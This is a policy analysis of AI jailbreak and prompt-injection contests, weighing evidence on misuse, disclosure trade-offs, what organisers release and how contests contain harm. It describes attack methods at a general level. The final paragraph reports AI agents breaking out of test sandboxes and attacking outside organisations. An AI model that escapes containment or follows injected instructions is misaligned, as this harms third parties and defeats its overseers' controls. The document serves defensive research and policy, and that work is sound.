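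Most jailbreaks that circulate online don't work very well, so someone who picked one at random would usually fail. *PromptTrend* (2025) collected jailbreaks from online communities and tested them on commercial models. Discord was the first source for 42.9% of them, and those succeeded 2.8% of the time, compared with 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for the code-sharing site GitHub.

However, people don't pick jailbreaks at random. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used votes from a jailbreak-sharing website to simulate two kinds of user. Its novices choose a jailbreak with a probability proportional to its total votes, while its experienced users choose whichever is gaining votes fastest. These are assumptions, not observations of real users. A contest could add evidence that an attack got past a known defence on a known model, whereas votes only show that it is popular. A published list of confirmed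 successes would save a novice much of the work of sorting through failures, even if every method on it was already familiar.

Most people who try jailbreaks are not dangerous. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly. About a quarter had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused to, often out of curiosity, for fun or to get information. This broad definition of jailbreaking would include someone who only rephrased a medical question, and people with criminal motives would be unlikely to mention them in a survey. Still, if jailbreaking is this common, developers can't assume that a person who pastes in a known jailbreak means harm.

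Some evidence also comes from indirect prompt injections that people have placed on real websites. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a large public crawl from October 2025, and added results from two other search services. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Within the crawl, injections appeared on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or roughly one in 87,000.

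Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the injections, but this doesn't necessarily mean that people copied from one another, since an owner can put the same text on every page of a site. One common template appeared 1,463 times on only two hosts, while another appeared on 1,018 different hosts. The second is better evidence that text spreads between sites, though one operator may control many of them.

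Few of the injections resembled the crimes that players simulate in contests. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify AI visitors and 1,500 to improve someone's reputation. The most common template was just a request for random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues tested injections on 13 models. The models complied at most 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, and 0.2–1.1% of the time when they could see its structure.

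This doesn't show that criminals ignore contest attacks. The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases taken from earlier research and public reports or built from variations on them. This method favored well-known wording and would have missed a new attack that used none of those phrases.

### Does copying help a beginner?

A student tournament offers a more direct comparison between copied attacks and others. *The Command Paradox*, an online analysis without peer review, describes an assignment for 785 data science students at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras in November 2025. Each student wrote one prompt to protect a code word and another to extract it, each limited to 100 characters. The organisers then ran every attack against every defence on gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, and the attacks extracted the code word in 3.3% of the 534,360 encounters.

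Some students submitted exactly the same text as others, and the analysis counts these prompts as copied. Copied attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the others. On the face of it, a beginner could more than double their success rate by using someone else's attack.

But the 7.6% is based on only 30 distinct attacks, shared among 83 of the 785 students. The tournament apparently ran each distinct text only once, because it lists 732 attacks, which is exactly 785 − 83 + 30. The comparison is therefore between 30 texts and 702 others, and a single unusually successful text could change the result. The best attack in the tournament beat 60.7% of the defences. If it was one of the 30, it alone contributed two of the 7.6 percentage points.

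Nobody observed the copying, either. Two students may have thought of the same short sentence or found it on the same website, and the most widely shared attack was already well known. The analysis suggests that many students waited to see what worked for others, but late attacks did no better than early ones (3.1% and 3.0%). Another reason for caution is that the analysis begins with the claim that defences full of commands leaked more often, but its later figures show that they leaked less.

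Students also chose what to copy, and presumably picked attacks they thought were good, so the result doesn't show that a typical published attack helps a beginner. This limitation matters less for the question of misuse, because someone planning misuse would also look for attacks with a good record. Copying helped defenders much less. Copied defences held 97.3% of the time and the others 96.7%, although there was little room for improvement. Many of the best defences gave the same fixed reply to everything, which made them secure but useless as chatbots.

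Even if the figures are right, the advantage of copying depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. The table assumes that each attempt uses a different attack and succeeds independently at the tournament's average rate.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, uncopied attacks | Chance of at least one success, copied attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 7.6% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 21.1% |
| 20 | 46.7% | 79.4% |
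| 100 | 95.7% | Over 99.9% |

In practice the chances would be lower, because some defences in the tournament never failed, but the general pattern should hold. A persistent attacker would probably succeed with or without copying a published attack, so copying mainly saves time. It helps most when an attacker gets only a few attempts, perhaps because the developer closes accounts that send suspicious messages.

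The tournament also had a harmless target. A model that reveals a code word won't necessarily help with a crime, and developers train models much harder to refuse such help. To measure marginal uplift properly, researchers could give one group of beginners a collection of contest attacks and another group only a search engine. Both groups would try to get past the same safeguards, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous requests. If the groups did equally well, publishing the collection would have added little.

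### When does publication favour defenders?

Security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish flaws in ordinary software. Supporters of publication say that criminals will find the flaws anyway and that defenders can't fix what they don't know about. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn AI researchers against adopting this view without checking that the reasons for it also apply to AI.

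How much a published attack helps attackers depends partly on what they would know without it. They may be able to discover the same thing themselves or learn it from one another. Those who can't must still be able to understand and apply what they read. The people who gain most are therefore those skilled enough to use the information but not skilled enough to discover it. This group is large when a discovery takes rare expertise but the published version takes hardly any skill to use. The full text of an attack that beat Claude Opus 4.5 fits this description quite well. A simple trick that beats a weak model is easy to use too, but many people could have found it on their own.

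Shevlane and Dafoe reject an argument that a contest organiser might make, that publishing an attack makes no difference when someone else will soon publish a similar one. If every organiser used this argument, each could truthfully say that its own release added little, while together they made a large collection available. Shevlane and Dafoe say researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. This is a good objection to judging releases one at a time, but it doesn't apply to attacks that are already public, because an organiser can't prevent the spread of something that every misuser can already find.

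Publishing a weakness helps defenders only if they didn't already know about it, have people to work on it, and can find a fix and get it to everyone affected. Finding and distributing a fix is usually feasible for ordinary software, because a company can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs update themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 publication that explained how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the locks, so locksmiths accused the researcher of being irresponsible.

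The paper tentatively concludes that publishing AI research will increase misuse more often than publishing software flaws does. But it was written before ChatGPT and focuses mainly on AI as a tool for deceiving people, such as software that imitates a chief executive's voice on the phone. Society can't easily stop trusting familiar voices, but a jailbreak exploits a weakness in the AI product itself, and the company that runs the product can change it. The paper's questions still apply to contest attacks, but its reasons for pessimism don't carry over directly.

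### What happened with software flaws

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) describe an attacker who weighs the likely gain from an attack against its cost. Suppose the attacker can make κ (kappa) attempts, each costing c. A success is worth ρ (rho), and each attempt succeeds with probability p. Getting a working attack in the first place costs C₀, in money or effort. The expected profit is

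κ(ρp − c) − C₀.

In the model, p is the share of computers that have the flaw and are still unpatched, so patching reduces p. Publication can reduce C₀ because the attacker no longer has to discover the flaw.

Suppose an attacker can send 1,000 messages at one cent each, 1% of them succeed, and each success is worth $50. The attack is worthwhile if it costs less than $490 to develop. If a patch cuts the success rate to 0.1%, that limit falls to $40. This would deter anyone who had to spend a week developing the attack, but not someone who had copied it for free. Fixes for language models are usually incomplete, so they protect much less once an attack is public.

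The model can't show whether publication increases attacks overall, so Arora and colleagues studied real ones. They used records from 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, to count attempts to exploit 328 flaws during nine short periods between November 2002 and December 2003. Attacks on a secret flaw slowly increased until someone published it, then fell rapidly. But when a vendor released a patch for a flaw that nobody had published, attacks jumped before gradually declining. Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw before many users have installed it.

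These results don't fully support either side of the disclosure debate. They are also more than 20 years old, and honeypots can't record attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Ransbotham and Mitra (2015) used far more data, 2.4 billion security alerts from 960 companies, according to their article in the LSE Business Review. They compared attacks on flaws that had been announced to everyone at once with attacks on flaws that had first been reported privately. Attacks on the publicly announced flaws started sooner, spread faster and reached more of the companies. They also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same for both groups.

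The researchers think attacks ended sooner because public announcements made companies protect themselves sooner, and attackers moved on once the attacks stopped working. They don't conclude that private reporting is always better. But the timing of attacks matters to victims even if the total number doesn't, because early attacks hit companies before they can prepare. Public announcement also had a larger effect in periods when researchers reported many flaws at once and security staff were presumably overworked. This is a reason not to publish thousands of contest attacks on the same day.

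### How far the comparison holds

A company that runs its own AI model can update it for every customer by changing it on its own servers, a clear advantage over most software vendors. Fixes for ordinary software can take a long time to arrive. *Aftershock* (2026) tracked fixes for flaws in Linux, the system underlying Android phones. Half of the fixes had reached the affected monthly versions of Android's core software after 21.5 days, but about 25% were still missing after 60 days. For Google's Pixel phones, the median delay was 181 days, based on only eight combinations of flaw and phone.

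The AI company's disadvantage is that its fix may do little to stop attacks. The attackers Ransbotham and Mitra studied apparently gave up because their attacks had stopped working. If attackers can get past an updated model by rewording the same attack, they have less reason to give up. Publication could then bring attacks forward without ending them sooner, and the total would rise. The finding that public disclosure left the total number of attacks unchanged is therefore a poor reason to publish attacks on language models.

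Publishing attacks on AI systems is more like disclosing flaws in ordinary software when the defence doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. If a company stops its agent from sending email without a person's approval, a reworded injection still can't make the agent send one unless the person approves it. Publishing the attack may push other companies to make the same change, as disclosure is meant to do in ordinary software. Dziemian and colleagues call for defences of this kind, which limit what an agent can do and keep outside material from controlling it.

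Publishing attacks also helps defenders less if they can get attacks another way. Developers in the Arena get them from Gray Swan, and OpenAI gets them from GPT-Red, so a public release gives these companies little that a private report wouldn't. Publication mainly helps outside researchers and smaller companies that build on other firms' models. The case for publishing full attack texts therefore depends largely on how much these groups need them.

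### Why misuse is hard to trace to a contest

The most direct evidence of harm would be a real crime committed with an attack from a contest. Even a developer that catches someone misusing its system would find this hard to establish, because its records contain the prompts the person sent but not where the person found them. The person may also have reworded the attack, or had another AI system do it, so that it no longer matches the published text. If the person ran a downloaded model, the developer has no record at all.

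Even an exact match wouldn't prove that the contest was the source, because players also bring in techniques from outside, and the attack may have been circulating before anyone used it in the contest. A player may also have posted the same text on Discord long before the organiser released any data. In that case the contest may still have encouraged someone to write the attack, but withholding the dataset would not have prevented the misuse.

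The lack of a confirmed case of misuse linked to a contest would not be strong evidence that contests are safe. A resemblance between a criminal's prompt and one from a contest is also not enough to show that the contest helped the criminal, since so many attacks use the same few ideas.

Developers that took part in the Arena could investigate this better than anyone else, because they can compare the successful attacks on their own models with what ordinary users send. For each attack, a developer could count close matches before the contest, during it, and after any public release. A jump only after the release would suggest that people were copying the published data, while steady use since before the contest would suggest another source. The developer could then check whether the people sending copied attacks were trying to do harm or were only curious.

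An organiser could make published attacks easier to trace by posting each one in several places and varying the wording slightly in each place, without changing how the attack works. If one version later turned up in an attempt to steal customer records, investigators would have a good idea where the attacker had found it. A careful attacker could remove the differences by rewriting the text, but the people most likely to gain from published attacks are beginners who copy and paste, and they are the least likely to rewrite them.

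## How do organisers decide what to publish?

A contest organiser receives the full text of every attack and must decide who else may read it. Organisers make much of this decision before the contest ends, because players accept terms when they sign up and sponsors want to know what they are paying for. An organiser who has promised to publish everything can't easily withhold an attack that turns out to be far more dangerous than anyone expected.

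### Full release

The organisers of the first HackAPrompt, in 2023, published nearly everything. More than 2,800 people competed for $37,500 in prizes. They tried to make one of three language models abandon its task, such as translating a sentence, and print a fixed phrase or reveal a hidden key. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes the collection of over 600,000 prompts. About 560,000 are trial runs from the contest's practice page, and 7.7% of those worked. Players entered the other 41,596 for scoring, and 83% of those worked. The smaller set would be much more useful to someone looking for an attack to copy, since the players had already left out most of the failures.

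Before the contest began, Schulhoff and colleagues told their sponsors, including OpenAI, that they planned to release the dataset. They saw no need to give companies an early look at it, arguing that jailbreaks were already easy to find online and that the dataset contained nothing harmful in itself. They also hoped that publishing it would draw attention to the risks and make companies more careful about where they use language models.

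The claim that the dataset is harmless is true of the models' outputs but less clearly true of the prompts. Schulhoff and colleagues explain that an attacker could keep a player's technique and replace the harmless phrase with a request for hateful text. They also report techniques they believed to be new, which seems inconsistent with their statement that the data adds no significant new vulnerabilities. However, the new technique they discuss at most length mainly stopped a model from adding words after the target phrase, which mattered a great deal for players' scores but would be of little use to a criminal.

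Schulhoff and colleagues also warn that the prompts may not work on later versions of the same models, and they had already found at least 6,000 that worked only some of the time. The release was probably low-risk, largely because the target was trivial and the models were soon out of date. Those reasons don't apply to a contest in which players steal customer records from a current AI agent.

Toyer and colleagues released 563,349 attacks and 118,377 defences from Tensor Trust, the mock-bank game. Each entry has a timestamp and a random player identifier, so researchers can trace how one player's ideas developed from attempt to attempt, which a list of successes alone wouldn't show. The consent form told players that everything they typed would become public and asked them not to enter real passwords. The university's research office had said the project didn't need an ethics board's review.

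Toyer and colleagues filtered the data mostly for offensive language. They used an automatic moderation tool to flag text that might break the game's rules, checked some of it by hand, and removed a small number of entries. They also searched for the worst swearing, words common in hate speech, and people's names. These checks would not catch a dangerous attack that was politely worded.

The researchers took more care over real products. By adapting attacks from the game, they got several commercial chatbots to make jokes they normally refused to make, and with further work they obtained bomb-making instructions from two AI products. They told the companies before publishing, as a courtesy, and then named the products in the paper. They justified publishing on the grounds that dedicated websites already offered jailbreaks for the latest version of each model, which would be more useful to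 a real attacker than a set from September 2023. This argument is stronger than just pointing out that jailbreaks exist online, because it gives a reason why an attacker would prefer a specific alternative to the released attacks.

Debenedetti and colleagues, who organised the SaTML contest about six-character secrets, were the most candid about the risks of publishing. They acknowledge that people could use the 137,063 chats to develop stronger attacks, or to train a model that breaks deployed defences automatically. They still published the chats, along with the 44 defences and the contest software, because they thought the risk from such a narrow contest was very limited and outweighed by the benefit to researchers. They had set up the contest partly because most systems of this kind are proprietary and companies rarely disclose their flaws, which left outsiders little to study.

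The contest is narrow, which is a good reason not to worry much about someone copying a particular attack. Training a model on the data is more worrying. With so many conversations, each labelled as a success or a failure, the model might learn general habits of persuasion as well as tricks for six-character strings. This use is realistic, since Gray Swan already trains its automated attacker, Shade, on contest data.

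The SaTML dataset carries the MIT licence, a standard software licence that lets people use, change and sell the material if they keep the copyright notice. Lakera's licence for the randomised Gandalf data is stricter and forbids attacking anyone's system without the owner's consent. Pfister and colleagues believe openness eventually leads to better security because other people can learn from the attacks. They say they added the licence to discourage misuse. Before publishing the 279,675 prompts, they used a program to detect personal information and removed the prompts that contained any.

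A licence like this can influence a company or university, which has a reputation to protect and can be sued, but it will do little to deter someone already planning a crime. Its main practical value may be to stop legitimate security firms from testing the attacks on other people's chatbots in the name of research.

An organiser can also publish one dataset and withhold the rest. Debenedetti and colleagues note that Lakera kept most of the data from the original Gandalf game private. The 279,675 published prompts equal about 0.7% of the 40 million prompts and guesses the game had collected by mid-2024. Lakera uses the game's data in the filter it sells, so it would have a business reason to keep most of it private even if publishing it were safe.

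### Singapore's sample prompts

An organiser can also publish what it learned without publishing the data. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has done this so far with its 2026 contest, in which over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected data from simulated applications. They worked through seven challenges in English and regional languages. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) gives three initial observations, and a full report is due later in the year.

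The report notes that simple prompts were enough to get data out of weakly protected applications, and it illustrates this by naming three types of technique and printing a sample prompt for each. The examples probably give almost no help to anyone planning misuse, because the applications were simulated and all three techniques are variations on old ideas that anyone could find in a few minutes. The samples may help a small business, though, because a manager will understand the danger faster by seeing how ordinary the wording is than by reading the name of a technique.

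IMDA could have made nearly the same point without the sample prompts. It explains that the techniques worked because models learn to be helpful and cooperative, which sometimes overrides their security instructions. Developers can act on that explanation, but if they had only the samples, they might just block those exact words. If IMDA prints samples in the full report too, it should first check each one against current products, because a prompt that is harmless in a simulation may still work elsewhere.

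Leaving out prompts wouldn't make a report useless to attackers, either. IMDA observes that applications tended to leak data faster in languages they weren't tuned for. In its example, a participant needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to extract data from an application in English, but got it immediately with one simple question in Khmer. This is a single comparison, and IMDA also found that an application could refuse a prompt once and obey it the next time, so luck may have played a part. But if the pattern is real, attackers could learn from it where to look, and editing the examples wouldn't hide it. Developers in Cambodia could also learn what they most need to test, which is a good reason to publish it.

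### Publishing a selection

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena was a harder case, because its players had made current commercial models take harmful actions. Gray Swan therefore gave different groups different amounts of the data. According to Dziemian and colleagues, anyone can download the test environment and try their own attacks in the contest's scenarios, but the download doesn't include the players' attacks. Developers that took part receive all the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, receive all the data.

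The public also gets 95 of the contest's 8,648 successful attacks, about 1.1%. All of them beat Qwen, an open-weight model, and none transferred to a closed model, which customers can use only through its developer's service or a partner's. The rule keeps Gray Swan from giving strangers a working attack on the products most people use. Companies that have built an agent on Qwen still face some risk.

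The rule also makes the public sample unrepresentative. The sample leaves out the attacks that reveal most about strong models, so researchers can't use it to find out why Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes fails. A defence could stop all 95 attacks and still do nothing about the ones that succeed against Opus. Researchers can use the sample to check that their software works, but a good score on it isn't evidence that an agent is secure.

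Gray Swan offers a partial remedy. It selected 2,679 successful attacks as a benchmark and will run them on request, so a developer can learn how a model performs without seeing the attacks. A small company could measure its security this way, but would still need to know what went wrong to fix it. The arrangement also relies on Gray Swan, which sells security testing, to treat every applicant fairly.

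Publishing the environment also carries some risk, because an attacker can use it to practise in private with automatic scoring. But a capable attacker could build a mock email assistant without much trouble, whereas many academic groups would struggle to create 41 realistic scenarios. The environment is therefore probably the most useful thing Gray Swan could publish at so little risk.

The rule for developers is harder to defend. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on other models too, but under the rule Google receives one that works on Gemini only if a player also tried it on Gemini during the contest. Companies are understandably reluctant to let rivals study their weaknesses. Gray Swan could address this by sending each developer every attack that works on its model in the later transfer tests, without revealing which model the attack was first written for.

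Gray Swan planned not to publish the best attacks from its earlier Agent Red Teaming challenge. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a benchmark of 4,700 attacks, with up to five for each combination of model and task, which a stricter automatic judge had rechecked. Gray Swan planned to keep them behind a private leaderboard to prevent misuse and to stop developers from tuning their models to the benchmark, which would be a reason for secrecy even if there were no risk of misuse.

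The same paper states that the test cases will be released publicly, which is consistent with a private leaderboard only if "test cases" means the scenarios and not the attacks. It also prints examples of successful attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most robust models in the contest, to illustrate common strategies. The selection no doubt reflects space limits and readers' needs, but a few good examples sorted by method may teach an attacker more than several thousand unsorted ones. Organisers who withhold a dataset because they are worried about misuse should apply the same test to the figures in their paper.

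### Keeping everything secret

The strictest terms apply to bounties on biological and chemical weapons risks. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) invited applications to look for a universal jailbreak, defined as a single prompt that would get a model to answer all ten of OpenAI's biology and chemistry safety questions. The first person to find one would earn $25,000, and the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would earn $10,000. OpenAI picked testers from a vetted list and from new applicants, and they had to accept a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, replies, findings and communications.

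OpenAI (2025) offered the same rewards for GPT-5 that autumn but added the condition that the prompt must not trigger its moderation system. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the task to five questions and kept the secrecy clause unchanged. OpenAI (2026) later doubled the reward to $50,000 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Since 27 July, only GPT-5.6 has been in scope.

The case for secrecy is strongest for universal jailbreaks. Publishing one before OpenAI had fixed it would be reckless, and publishing it afterwards could still be dangerous if a reworded version worked.

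But the NDA covers much more than prompts. Testers can't announce that they broke the safeguards, or offer a month of failed attempts as evidence that the safeguards held. Outsiders also can't tell why OpenAI raised the reward. Perhaps nobody had found a universal jailbreak when the reward was lower, or perhaps several people had and OpenAI wanted more. Outsiders would have to rely on the company's own account, and the company has an obvious interest in the answer.

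The clause on findings could also delay fixes at other companies. If a tester suspects that a prompt written for GPT-5.5 would work on a rival's model, she can't warn the rival without OpenAI's permission, even though the rival's customers could do just as much harm with the answers. Small developers are in the worst position, because they aren't told about the attacks and are the least able to pay specialists to find them.

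Testers under an NDA also can't show employers their work, as they could with a public bug report or a conference talk. The prize money compensates only those who win.

OpenAI could reduce most of these drawbacks without publishing any prompts. It could say how many people it admitted, how many hours they spent, how many universal jailbreaks they found and how long each fix took. It could also let an outside body, such as the UK institute, read the reports and confirm the figures. Someone who wants to misuse the model might learn from these figures that a jailbreak existed, but most such people probably assume that already.

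HackAPrompt 2.0 dealt with the same subject much more publicly. Learn Prompting, which runs the contest, used its 2025 newsletter *NEW* to announce a track on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats with a $50,000 prize pool, and invited readers to jailbreak AI systems. OpenAI was the sponsor. In June, Learn Prompting added four more challenges, extended the deadline and raised the prize pool to $65,000.

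The contest was supposed to have five tracks, from one for beginners to one on future attacks. Learn Prompting said the aim was to discover flaws now so that people can protect against them in the real world. This is the usual argument for open research, but the justification for releasing the 2023 data doesn't apply to the weapons track. Schulhoff and colleagues could say that their dataset contained nothing harmful because the models had only printed a silly phrase or a made-up key. When a player gets weapons advice from a model, the reply itself may be dangerous. An organiser would have to remove the replies, and probably many of the prompts, before releasing a comparable dataset.

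The table compares the main decisions. An asterisk marks a reason inferred from what the organiser did.

| Contest or programme | Material released | To whom | When | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt | Over 600,000 prompts | Everyone | 2023 | Jailbreaks were already online, and the data contained nothing harmful |
| Tensor Trust | 563,349 attacks and 118,377 defences | Everyone | 2023 | To help researchers study prompt injection |
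| SaTML | 137,063 chats, 44 defences and the software | Everyone | 2024 | Little risk in such a narrow contest |
| Gandalf, randomised edition | 279,675 prompts | Everyone, under a licence against misuse | 2025 | Openness improves security |
| Agent Red Teaming challenge | A few example attacks, with test cases promised | Everyone, but 4,700 attacks planned for a private leaderboard | 2025 | To prevent misuse and training to the test |
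| Singapore's challenge | Initial findings with sample prompts | Everyone | 2026 | To show how simple the attacks were* |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | The environment and 95 attacks | Everyone | 2026 | To support research without exposing closed models* |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Attacks on a developer's own models and on open-weight ones | Participating developers | 2026 | To help them make models more robust |
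| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | All attacks | UK and US institutes | 2026 | To support research on robustness |
| OpenAI's biology bounties | Nothing by the testers | OpenAI only | 2025–2026 | To keep universal jailbreaks from spreading* |

The newer contests in the table generally release less, but they also test more dangerous things. Organisers may be releasing less because the attacks are more dangerous, rather than because they have become more cautious in general. Microsoft's email contest still published its players' attacks in full in 2025.

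### Telling developers first

Security researchers often use coordinated disclosure as a compromise between secrecy and immediate publication. The person who finds a flaw tells the affected developer, allows time for a repair and then publishes some or all of the details. Toyer and colleagues followed part of this process by contacting the companies whose products they had tested, while Schulhoff and colleagues decided against it.

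The procedure is harder to follow for language models, because a model that blocks one version of an attack may still be vulnerable to others. Organisers and developers therefore need to agree on what counts as a repair. For example, they could require the attack's success rate to fall below a set level when new testers reword it. They also need to set a firm end date for the waiting period, or a developer could delay publication indefinitely by saying that the repair isn't finished.

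The other difficulty is that one attack often affects several companies. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes three changes to how people report flaws in AI systems. Testers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, with a safe harbour that protects testers who keep to the rules. A shared system would pass each report to every organisation the flaw affects.

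Contests would benefit most from the shared system. An organiser can't sensibly write 8,648 separate reports, but it can group attacks that use the same idea. The 63 near-identical attacks from one player in the Arena could become a single report, with the success rate on each model. Every affected developer would receive it on the same day and know when a general description would become public. Google would then see attacks first written for Claude, which it doesn't now, and small companies would have at least a description to work from. But the system would need tight security, because a database of working attacks on every major model would be worth stealing.

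0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI, already publishes reports in something like a standard form. It releases a dataset of disclosures weekly, with two levels of detail. Most entries give the type of flaw, the affected model, the researcher's name and a summary of the risk. 0DIN publishes full technical details only for entries it has approved for complete release.

This arrangement avoids some of the drawbacks of an NDA. Researchers get public credit, and outsiders can see which models people have found flaws in and what kinds of flaw they are. Readers can't use the summaries to repeat an attack and check a claim, and a model may have many entries just because more researchers tested it. But a contest organiser could copy the format with little extra work, since it already knows who submitted each attack and which model it worked on.

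### What players publish themselves

Players keep their own copies of their attacks, and those who do well often want to explain how. Capture-the-flag players have long written up their solutions, and AI contests have encouraged this. HackAPrompt's organisers asked the top three teams for statements about their strategies and printed them with the paper. SaTML's organisers gave winners travel grants to present their methods at the conference.

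On 22 June 2025, Repossi, a participant in HackAPrompt 2.0's weapons-related track, published his team's final write-up, *Advanced multimodal and multimodel Prompt Hacking* (Repossi, 2025). He says that the team came fourth out of 50 and that the post explains the techniques and reasoning behind the result. Less than a month later, OpenAI, the contest's sponsor, began taking applications for the bounty, which covers much the same subject but bars testers from disclosing anything they find.

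The two exercises may have carried different risks. A write-up can help defenders and other players, but it can also undo much of what an organiser gains by withholding data, because it picks out the best attacks and explains them. A raw dataset consists mostly of failures, and readers have to work out for themselves why the other attempts succeeded. An organiser that withholds the dataset but lets winners publish freely may be protecting the material that is less useful to attackers.

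Banning write-ups would go too far for most contests. It would take away one of the main rewards for people unlikely to win money, and some players would post anonymously anyway, where neither the organiser nor the developer could ask for changes. An organiser has more influence if it pays prizes only after reviewing the write-up and promises to finish the review by a fixed date.

Reviewers could let players publish nearly everything that demonstrates skill. Players could name the general type of attack, report how often it worked on each model, explain what harm it could do and propose a fix. They could withhold the exact wording of the prompt until the affected developers had responded, or keep it private if the attack was meant to obtain weapons advice. The panel at DEF CON in 2024 already judged players on much of this information, and an employer would learn more from it than from a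 clever prompt.

However, even a general description is becoming more useful to attackers. OpenAI's GPT-Red turned a method already listed in a contest paper into a far more reliable attack. The idea may not have come from the paper, and few people have a system like GPT-Red. But as such systems spread, more people will be able to turn a one-line description into a working attack, and organisers will gain less by removing the prompts and publishing the rest.

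## How do organisers prevent harm during a contest?

A contest can do harm while it is running, regardless of what the organiser publishes later. A player may come away with usable instructions for a weapon, or an AI agent may attack a computer outside the contest. Players are also at risk from what they read and from companies that mistake their testing for crime. Gray Swan's Arena is a useful example of how an organiser tries to prevent these harms because its controls apply from sign-up until the contest ends.

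### Entry and conduct

In mid-2025, Gray Swan required players to be at least 18, allowed them one account each and barred entrants from Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria and Cuba. The age limit keeps children away from harmful material. The country rule is presumably about sanctions, since the same terms cover whether Gray Swan can legally send prize money abroad. Neither rule does much to keep out dangerous players, because a criminal in a permitted country could meet every condition. The terms also describe no check on anyone's age or location.

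Players then agree to rules of conduct. For the spring 2025 agent contest, Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* required them to keep successful attacks private until 30 days after the event. The rule slows the spread of attacks, but its main purpose may be fairness, because the Arena's general terms banned sharing only until Gray Swan had awarded the prizes. After the 30 days, players could post an attack even if the developer had not fixed the weakness.

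At the DEF CON conference that August, players also had to agree not to commit illegal acts or disrupt external systems, according to Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33*. This agreement should restrain honest players who might get carried away, but it can't restrain an AI agent that a player has persuaded to ignore its instructions.

Another rule in both contests may increase the risk. The model had to produce most of the harmful content itself, so players couldn't win by pasting in a dangerous text for the model to repeat. This makes the result meaningful, but on a dangerous subject it also means that winners receive harmful information they may not have had before.

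### The choice of target

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn in October 2026 that every model on the public Arena has guardrails. The company also runs private arenas for AI developers. These sometimes use models without guardrails and are open only to vetted participants who sign non-disclosure agreements. The public therefore doesn't get access to a model that would answer dangerous questions without being attacked.

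But a model can have only some of its guardrails in place. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the models kept their safety training, but Gray Swan asked developers to switch off their separate filters. Removing the filters adds little risk when players are trying to make an AI agent hide an imaginary email. It would add much more if they were asking about nerve agents, because the filters might be the main protection.

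The private arenas rely on trust instead. Vetting and secrecy agreements make a leak less likely and let Gray Swan hold someone responsible if one happens, but participants can still remember what an unguarded model produced.

### Simulated tools and sandboxes

Agents in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena could take harmful actions without hurting anyone because their environment was mostly simulated. Dziemian and colleagues explain that when an agent used a tool such as email, it received either a prewritten response or one that a language model invented. For agents that operate a screen, the organisers built simple web pages, including a booking system. The judging program only had to check which action the agent requested, so the organisers didn't need a real garage door to test whether an agent would open one.

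An organiser can also provide a real tool but limit what the agent can lose. In a game run by Stormrae (2026), an agent controlled a real cryptocurrency wallet, and 14,959 players tried to talk it out of the money. They sent 64,526 prompts, and five players succeeded, collecting over $28,000. These figures come from the company's press release. If the agent controlled nothing else, it couldn't lose more than the wallet held. However, this limit didn't protect the players' own money. They bought credits, and 70% of what they spent went into the prize pool. With only five winners, most of those who paid presumably got nothing back.

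Coding agents are harder to contain with fake tools. In the Arena, they ran commands in copies of real software projects. Organisers of such contests need a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep programs from reaching anything outside it. Sandboxing matters less for a chatbot, because its answer does nothing until a person acts on it. An agent that can run code may be able to attack another computer as soon as it finds a connection, and it can try many routes before anyone notices.

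A sandbox has to control both where code runs and what it can contact. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* describes how the cloud company Vercel does this. The code runs in a container inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so code that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine. A firewall outside the virtual machine checks every outgoing connection against the customer's rules, and it can add passwords to those connections so that the AI agent never sees them. The firewall is necessary as well as the virtual machine because an agent with an open internet connection can attack a stranger's website without escaping.

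In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments and attacked other companies. ITPro reports that one outside company, Irregular, had hosted the environments for all three developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. These incidents happened in developers' evaluations, but a public contest could face the same problem, and it also pays people to make agents misbehave.

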